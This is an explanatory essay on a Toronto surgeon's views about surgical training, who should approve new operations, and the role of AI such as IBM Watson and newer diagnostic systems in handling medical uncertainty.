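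Toale and colleagues (2022), in *Training to proficiency in surgery using simulation*, accept the same conflict but question how much of the learning has to happen on patients. They note that a surgeon's learning curve is measurable and can harm patients directly through mistakes or indirectly by making operations slower and more expensive. Trainees could instead practise on simulators until they reach a set standard, then pass a test before operating.

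If this works, Brenna and Das can justify less. They excuse imperfect care because society can't get surgeons any other way, and that reason doesn't cover mistakes a trainee could have made on a simulator. It would still apply to whatever a simulator can't teach, and every trainee would still have a first real patient. Toale and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would need heavy investment in simulators and an overhaul of surgical training.

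### Who should approve a new operation?

The first patients to have a new operation are in a similar position, since they take risks that may mostly benefit later patients. At many hospitals, a surgeon who wants to try an experimental procedure must submit a protocol to the research ethics board, the committee that approves research on human subjects. Das thinks the hospital's Surgeon-in-Chief should oversee such operations instead.

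He explained why in an interview with The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper. One problem is that research ethics boards often have no surgeons on them, because the work takes time and surgeons have little to spare. The other is that surgeons develop an operation by revising it from one patient to the next, as they notice during surgery what they could do better, and each revision needs an amendment and another review by the board.

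A Surgeon-in-Chief understands the operation and can approve a change quickly. Das said the model evolved at Toronto General Hospital and that Toronto Western and St. Michael's later adopted it, so he was defending the system at his own hospital.

He thinks there should be limits on what surgeons can try. He told the newspaper that the case for a new technique depends on how good the existing one is. Doctors can often offer experimental chemotherapy to patients whose cancer has returned, because those patients usually have no effective alternative. It's much harder to justify a new operation when the old one is safe and works well.

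Das made the case to bioethicists in a 2019 commentary in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, written with Martin McKneally, a Toronto surgeon and bioethicist. They were responding to an article by Jake Earl, who argued that doctors who try something new should justify both departing from standard care and not running a proper research study.

Das and McKneally describe a Toronto policy in which an innovation committee works with the Surgeon-in-Chief. In *Knowing One's Way Around*, an editorial on Earl's article and the responses to it, Agich calls the policy "nuanced". He explains that each operation is a test that informs the next, so it makes more sense to hold surgeons to a defined goal than to a fixed protocol.

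Das and McKneally end with an example from Toronto General. Surgeons there removed both of a patient's lungs and used a machine to oxygenate the blood until they could transplant donor lungs. This would be reckless at a hospital that couldn't count on finding donors, but Toronto General's transplant programme was large enough for its surgeons to assure patients that a transplant would follow. A Surgeon-in-Chief would know this, but an outside reviewer might not.

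Das concedes that the model has a weakness, which is that the person in charge of oversight may want the operation to go ahead. "I gain prestige by work that I do as an innovator", he told The Varsity. The hospital gains prestige too, he said, and he warned that this could cloud a Surgeon-in-Chief's judgment. The committee would help only if it included people with nothing to gain from the surgeon's success.

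Agich illustrates the danger with the case of the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who transplanted tissue-engineered windpipes into eight patients, seven of whom died. Several institutions failed to control their "star" clinician. Agich doesn't conclude that research ethics boards are the answer, because formal review can also fail when money or prestige interferes.

Other bioethicists hold positions that conflict with the Toronto model. Some want less institutional control, and others want more independent review. In *Let Us Not Take the Ethics Out of Innovative Practice*, a reply to Earl, Bunnik (2019) objects to any compulsory institutional approval when a doctor tries something new for an individual patient. She argues that doctors should consult colleagues but make the decision themselves.

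Her main example is Thomas Starzl, who attempted the first human liver transplant in 1963 after practising on nearly 200 animals. He asked a trusted colleague for advice and went ahead. The three-year-old patient died, but liver transplants soon became an established treatment. Bunnik worries that doctors who have to fill in forms will start asking whether they are following the rules rather than whether they are doing the right thing.

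Starzl's story is a risky basis for policy, because people remember him for having been right. Macchiarini's patients needed someone other than their surgeon to make the decision.

*Uterus Transplantation as a Surgical Innovation* argues, contrary to Bunnik, that trained and accredited research ethics committees should independently oversee all surgical innovation. It shares Das's concern that general committees may lack experience of surgery, and accepts that hospitals may need other processes to avoid delays, but unlike him, it treats independence as essential.

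In *Oversight in Surgical Innovation*, Gupta, Muskens and colleagues (2018) reviewed the existing arrangements, which ranged from trusting the surgeon to departmental, hospital and centralised committees, and found them fragmented. As a compromise, they proposed matching the kind of oversight to the ethical risk of the innovation. A Surgeon-in-Chief could then approve a small change to a familiar operation, while people outside the department would review a riskier one.

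This looks better than relying on the Surgeon-in-Chief for everything. Das's complaints about research ethics boards are mostly practical, and a hospital could deal with many of them by appointing surgeons to the board or letting it approve a range of changes in advance. The conflict of interest is harder to fix, because a Surgeon-in-Chief will always have a stake in the hospital's reputation.

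## What does he argue about AI and uncertainty in medicine?

Das argues that doctors should use uncertainty to compare possible diagnoses and treatments, because neither they nor an AI system can eliminate it. He developed this argument with Felipe Morgado and Vinyas Harish, two MD/PhD students at the University of Toronto, and Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School.

The argument goes back to a talk at the Centre for Ethics on 8 January 2019. The announcement, *Artificial Intelligence, Medical Diagnostics and the Limits of Certainty* (Morgado and Das, 2019), described two attitudes to uncertainty. Some people see it as a "bug" to minimise, while others see it as a core feature of making decisions, which helps in weighing one solution against another. Morgado and Das took the second view. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinical Decision Making* (Harish, Morgado and colleagues, 2021), published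 in *Academic Medicine* with Das as the last of four authors, developed the argument in full.

### Diagnosis as changing odds

Harish and colleagues describe diagnosis as a two-step process. First, the doctor lists the diseases a patient might have and estimates how likely each is. The doctor then raises or lowers those estimates with each new finding, until one diagnosis is likely enough to act on.

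As a made-up example, suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A test has 90% sensitivity, so it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, so it is negative in 90% of people who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the test detects 90 of them. It is also wrongly positive in 90 of the 900 who don't have it. Only half of the 180 positive results are therefore correct. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%, much less than most people expect from a test that is right nine times out of ten.

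A second positive result, from a different but equally accurate test, would raise the probability to 90%, and a third to about 99%, provided the tests don't tend to make the same mistakes. The probability never reaches 100%, and the third test adds far less than the first two. By the same arithmetic, most of the one-year alarms from Das's own brain metastasis models would be false.

Predicting what will happen to the patient adds more uncertainty. The doctor has to assume that the risks found in a study apply to a wider group of patients, then judge how well this patient fits that group.

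### Comparing options

Harish and colleagues want clinicians to treat uncertainty as a "relative measure" rather than something to minimise. They don't define the term formally, but their example gives a fair idea of it. When the probability of a disease is 50%, a doctor could keep testing to get closer to 99%, or could ask whether treating the patient now is better than waiting or looking for something else. A probability of 50% is enough if the disease kills quickly and the treatment is safe, but probably not if the treatment is brain surgery.

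This is sensible advice, but their main reason for it is weak. They point out that nobody can eliminate diagnostic uncertainty, but people can want to minimise it without believing they can eliminate it. Hospitals can't eliminate infections either, and they are still right to minimise them.

A better reason is that reducing uncertainty has drawbacks and is only worthwhile if the answer could change what the doctor does. A biopsy is hard to justify if the patient will get the same treatment whatever it shows. On this reading, comparing options doesn't really conflict with reducing uncertainty, because doctors can use the comparison to decide which uncertainties are worth reducing.

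Doctors can also make mistakes when comparing options. Harish and colleagues cite Redelmeier and Shafir's finding that family doctors who had more than one drug to choose from were less likely to prescribe any. Harish and colleagues suggest that a decision support system (software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to a clinician, who decides) could help by gathering details from across the patient's record. But a system that produces a longer list of reasonable options could also make the problem worse.

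### Watson and "Toronto"

Their main example is Watson, a system IBM built to answer questions in ordinary language. In 2011 it beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* by a wide margin. IBM called its method DeepQA, and it had four steps:

1. Watson analysed the question to see whether it had more than one interpretation.
2. It searched many databases and generated thousands of possible answers.
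3. A collection of algorithms scored each answer, using learned relationships between words and phrases.
4. It weighted the scores and ranked the answers by confidence.

Watson tried to answer only if its confidence in its top answer passed a threshold. Human contestants also answer when they feel confident, but they usually sense at once whether they know something, while Watson had to calculate its confidence.

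In a final round about American cities, Watson answered "Toronto". Harish and colleagues explain that Watson worked with probabilities, so it couldn't rule out any answer, even one that was obviously wrong to the audience. They see this as a warning that any system that makes decisions under uncertainty will sometimes make mistakes that look absurd to people.

They leave out that contestants must write something down in the final round, so Watson couldn't stay silent as it could earlier in the show. Its low confidence in "Toronto" was the right warning. The main lesson for a hospital may be to let software decline to answer, and to show doctors its confidence when it does answer.

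Harish and colleagues also misleadingly present Watson as an example of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Despite the name DeepQA, they themselves describe a system that combined scores from many separate algorithms, which isn't what researchers normally mean by deep learning. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, describe Watson's later cancer system only as machine learning, the broader field that includes deep learning.

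Because of this difference, Watson isn't good evidence for Harish and colleagues' reasonable warning that many deep learning systems are black boxes, whose behaviour even their creators can't fully explain. It is better evidence of what happens when software gives people a ranked list of answers.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM then applied Watson to cancer care. Watson for Oncology extracted details from a patient's record, such as the stage of the cancer, test results and other illnesses, and showed them to the doctor to check. It then listed possible treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. Each treatment came with links to published evidence.

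People compared Watson's progress to a doctor's training. After researchers trained it on medical literature in 2011, one of them called it "as good as the smartest second-year medical student". It passed the US medical licensing exam in 2012 and then did a "residency" at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where it got most of its training. In June 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, promised that Watson would soon deal with "what causes 80% of the cancer in the world". MD Anderson Cancer Center, which had also helped train it, had ended its partnership a few months earlier.

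The results were much more modest. Harish and colleagues cite an estimate that Watson changed the course of care in only 2% to 10% of cases worldwide, or 1,680 to 8,400 patients. They found no published research on whether it helped patients live longer. For comparison, they cite a study in which referral to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields, changed the surgical recommendation for 52% of breast cancer patients. The two figures come from different kinds of patients, and a change isn't always an improvement.

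IBM preferred to cite how often Watson agreed with doctors. Di Nucci and colleagues quote a study from India in which Watson and a group of cancer specialists agreed on 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers, and one from Thailand with 83% agreement overall. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted agreement if the doctors' choice was anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists. IBM also funded the first study, and some of its employees co-authored the second.

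Agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, since two groups of oncologists may agree because both are right or because they share the same habits. A second opinion is most useful when it differs from the first, but these studies count such differences against Watson. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between giving software a task because it does it better and giving it the task to save people's time. High agreement could support using software to save time, but not the claim that it does the task better.

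Doctors in other countries told researchers that advice learned from oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York might not suit their own patients, who could be very different from that hospital's generally affluent ones. In the Thai study, some of the disagreement arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the US, especially for stomach cancer. Harish and colleagues conclude that hospitals should check an AI system's recommendations against local needs, resources and expertise before following them.

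This is probably the most useful conclusion of the case study, but it has little to do with relative uncertainty. Watson for Oncology's main problems were narrow training, weak evidence and extravagant marketing, so even doctors who understood probability perfectly would have had no good reason to trust its recommendations.

### When there is no right answer to check

Harish and colleagues are more persuasive about treatment. Researchers can often test a diagnostic system against a gold standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. There may be no such standard for a treatment plan, because the plan also depends on the patient's other illnesses, what the patient wants and what the health system can provide. Two experts can recommend very different plans that work about equally well.

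In that situation it makes little sense to ask whether the software got the answer right, so Harish and colleagues ask whether it should count as a nonhuman member of the tumour board. They leave the question open. The comparison is appealing because a board expects its members to disagree and to explain themselves. But a human member can be questioned about a recommendation and held responsible for it, and it isn't clear how either would work with software.

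Such software can be tested even without a gold standard. A trial could randomly assign patients to doctors who use the system and doctors who don't, then compare how long and how well the patients live. This would show whether the software helped, though not which plan was best for any one patient.

### What doctors should learn

In a survey that Harish and colleagues cite, two-thirds of doctors said they weren't confident in their understanding of tests and probability. Software that gives its advice as a percentage will be of limited use to them. Harish and colleagues propose that medical training should cover:

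- the dangers of excessive testing
- Bayesian statistics, in which people update a probability as evidence arrives, as in the worked example above
- how to examine AI systems for bias, as doctors already learn to do with published studies
- reasoning under uncertainty, which they want medical schools to assess as well as teach

As an example of bias, they cite a widely used commercial algorithm meant to find patients with complex medical needs. It used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need, which biased it against Black patients.

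They say less about regulation. They report that, as of April 2020, policymakers hadn't discussed the role of uncertainty in decision support systems based on deep learning, and they mention legal scholars who want developers to disclose the information behind their algorithms. Neither this paper nor the one Das co-wrote in 2024 discusses AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or catastrophic risk.

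### The 90% figure

The 2019 announcement and the abstract of the 2021 paper both open with the claim that doctors fail to reach a diagnosis explaining the patient's symptoms in up to, or nearly, 90% of outpatient visits. The abstract attributes this to a 1989 study, almost certainly one by Kroenke and Mangelsdorff, which measured something narrower.

*Medically Unexplained Symptoms in Primary Care* (Katon and Walker, 1998) describes patients who came to a general internal medicine clinic with one of 14 common symptoms, such as fatigue, headache or back pain. After a year, doctors had found a bodily disease that explained the symptom in only 10% to 15% of them. Those 14 symptoms account for about 40% of primary care visits. Even if the result held everywhere, these unexplained symptoms would account for roughly 35% of all visits, and the result doesn't cover visits for other symptoms.

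A doctor can also reach a diagnosis without finding an organic cause, for example by correctly tracing a patient's headaches to depression. Harish and colleagues write "organic diagnosis" in the body of their paper but leave out "organic" in the abstract, which many more people will read.

Other estimates vary widely. *Physical Symptoms in Primary Care*, a later study of 1,000 patients at four clinics by Kroenke, Spitzer and colleagues, found that each common symptom lacked a physical explanation in only 16% to 33% of cases. Harish and colleagues themselves cite a review that puts unexplained symptoms at 10% to 15% of general practice consultations. In *Why Bioethics Should Be Concerned With Medically Unexplained Symptoms*, O'Leary (2018) attributes part of the variation to researchers using the term in two ways. Some mean every symptom for which doctors haven't found a biological cause,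 and others mean only those with mainly psychological or social causes.

The thesis doesn't depend on the 90% figure, since it only needs uncertainty to be common and impossible to eliminate. The figure matters more to the hope that AI could fix the problem. Dwamena (2007), in *High Utilizing Primary Care Patients with Medically Unexplained Symptoms*, appears to describe the same 1989 study, and reports that doctors ran tests on 70% of the patients but found organic disease in only 16%. She also cites a follow-up study in which about 70% of patients were better within two weeks. Many of these people probably had no disease for a better system to find, so Dwamena's account supports the warning about excessive testing better than the abstract's does.

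### A more hopeful paper

Das returned to the subject with a different group of co-authors. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* (Alli, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic than the 2021 paper. Alli and Hossain wrote the first draft, and Das and the Toronto physician Ross Upshur revised it. The 2021 paper is probably closer to Das's own thinking, since it grew out of a talk he gave.

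Alli and colleagues distinguish reducible uncertainty, which concerns things doctors don't know but could find out, from irreducible uncertainty, which concerns things nobody can know. They expect AI to help mainly with the reducible kind, which they trace to missing information and to doctors' limited skill and biases. For example, software that writes up a consultation could give the doctor more time to ask questions, and some patients will tell a computer things they wouldn't tell a doctor. They also cite a triage tool that was 27% more accurate than the average nurse.

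They are too hopeful that AI can avoid bias. They suggest that it could settle disagreements between doctors by giving advice that doesn't depend on anyone's personal beliefs, but later acknowledge that the data used to build these tools can contain racial bias. Bias doesn't require personal beliefs, as the commercial algorithm in the 2021 paper shows.

Their best example of irreducible uncertainty uses the economist Ludwig von Mises's distinction between class probability, which is the risk for a group, and case probability, which concerns one person. Alli and colleagues report that 14% of smokers develop lung cancer by age 80. A doctor might tell a 65-year-old smoker that the risk is 14%, but the doctor can't know from that figure whether this patient will develop the disease.

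AI can help by putting the patient in a more suitable group. The 14% covers all smokers, including those who already had cancer by 65, so a better group would be 65-year-old smokers who don't have it yet. Accounting for genes, other illnesses and exposure to pollution would narrow the group further. The estimate should improve each time, but it will still describe a group rather than the individual patient.

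The other example is model uncertainty, which arises because every theory of a disease simplifies it. Alli and colleagues contradict themselves about whether it can be reduced. They list it as irreducible, then introduce it as "another reducible form of uncertainty", and finally say that it will persist despite advances in AI. This may just be a slip, but the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less clear than they suggest. Better models reduce model uncertainty without eliminating it, and the same is true of the smoker's risk.

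Alli and colleagues also state that nobody had explored the relationship between AI and medical uncertainty in the literature. Das had co-written a paper on it three years earlier, in 2021, which isn't among their 51 references. Tretter had also written about how AI can reduce medical uncertainty, in *AI and Ethics* in 2023. Leaving out Das's earlier paper is odd and weakens their argument, because it raises the question they most needed to answer: how much effort should doctors put into reducing uncertainty that AI could reduce?

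The earlier preprint by Alli and colleagues ended more cautiously, with a call to reform medical education so that students don't learn incorrect information and harm patients. The published version still warns about false information from chatbots, but puts more weight on teaching students to use AI and eventually to help build it.

### What newer systems change

AI has become much better at diagnosis since Das and his co-authors wrote these papers. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures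 were 80% and 47%.

This makes one part of the 2021 paper out of date. Harish and colleagues thought AI had done best in fields dominated by images, such as skin cancer, and pointed out that most diagnosis is different because the patient's account guides what the doctor looks for next. MAI-DxO gathered its information step by step, much as a doctor does. Its results also support the 2024 paper's claim that AI can reduce the uncertainty caused by doctors' limited knowledge.

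The central thesis still holds, since the system was wrong in 17% of the very hard cases and 20% of the emergency ones. The results also don't help much with treatment. The researchers could mark the diagnoses as right or wrong because each case had a known answer, and Harish and colleagues say a treatment plan often doesn't have one.

Harish and colleagues ask what it means for a system to be 76% confident that a patient has myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders, and they doubt that a doctor's intuition could produce such a precise number. One reasonable answer is that if the system is well calibrated, about 76 of every 100 patients to whom it gives that figure will have the disease. A hospital can check this against its records.

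A language model's stated confidence may be unreliable. In *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes in a model's settings or in the wording of a question can change its answer, and that the confidence it reports can vary too. One method they propose is to measure semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. Newer models may be more consistent than the ones they reviewed, but a model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

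Atf and colleagues share Das's general outlook and treat uncertainty as a normal part of medical knowledge. But comparing options by their probabilities works only if the probabilities are roughly right. A doctor who chooses between two treatments because a model gives one a 76% chance of success and the other 60% could easily choose the worse one if nobody has checked whether those numbers are accurate.
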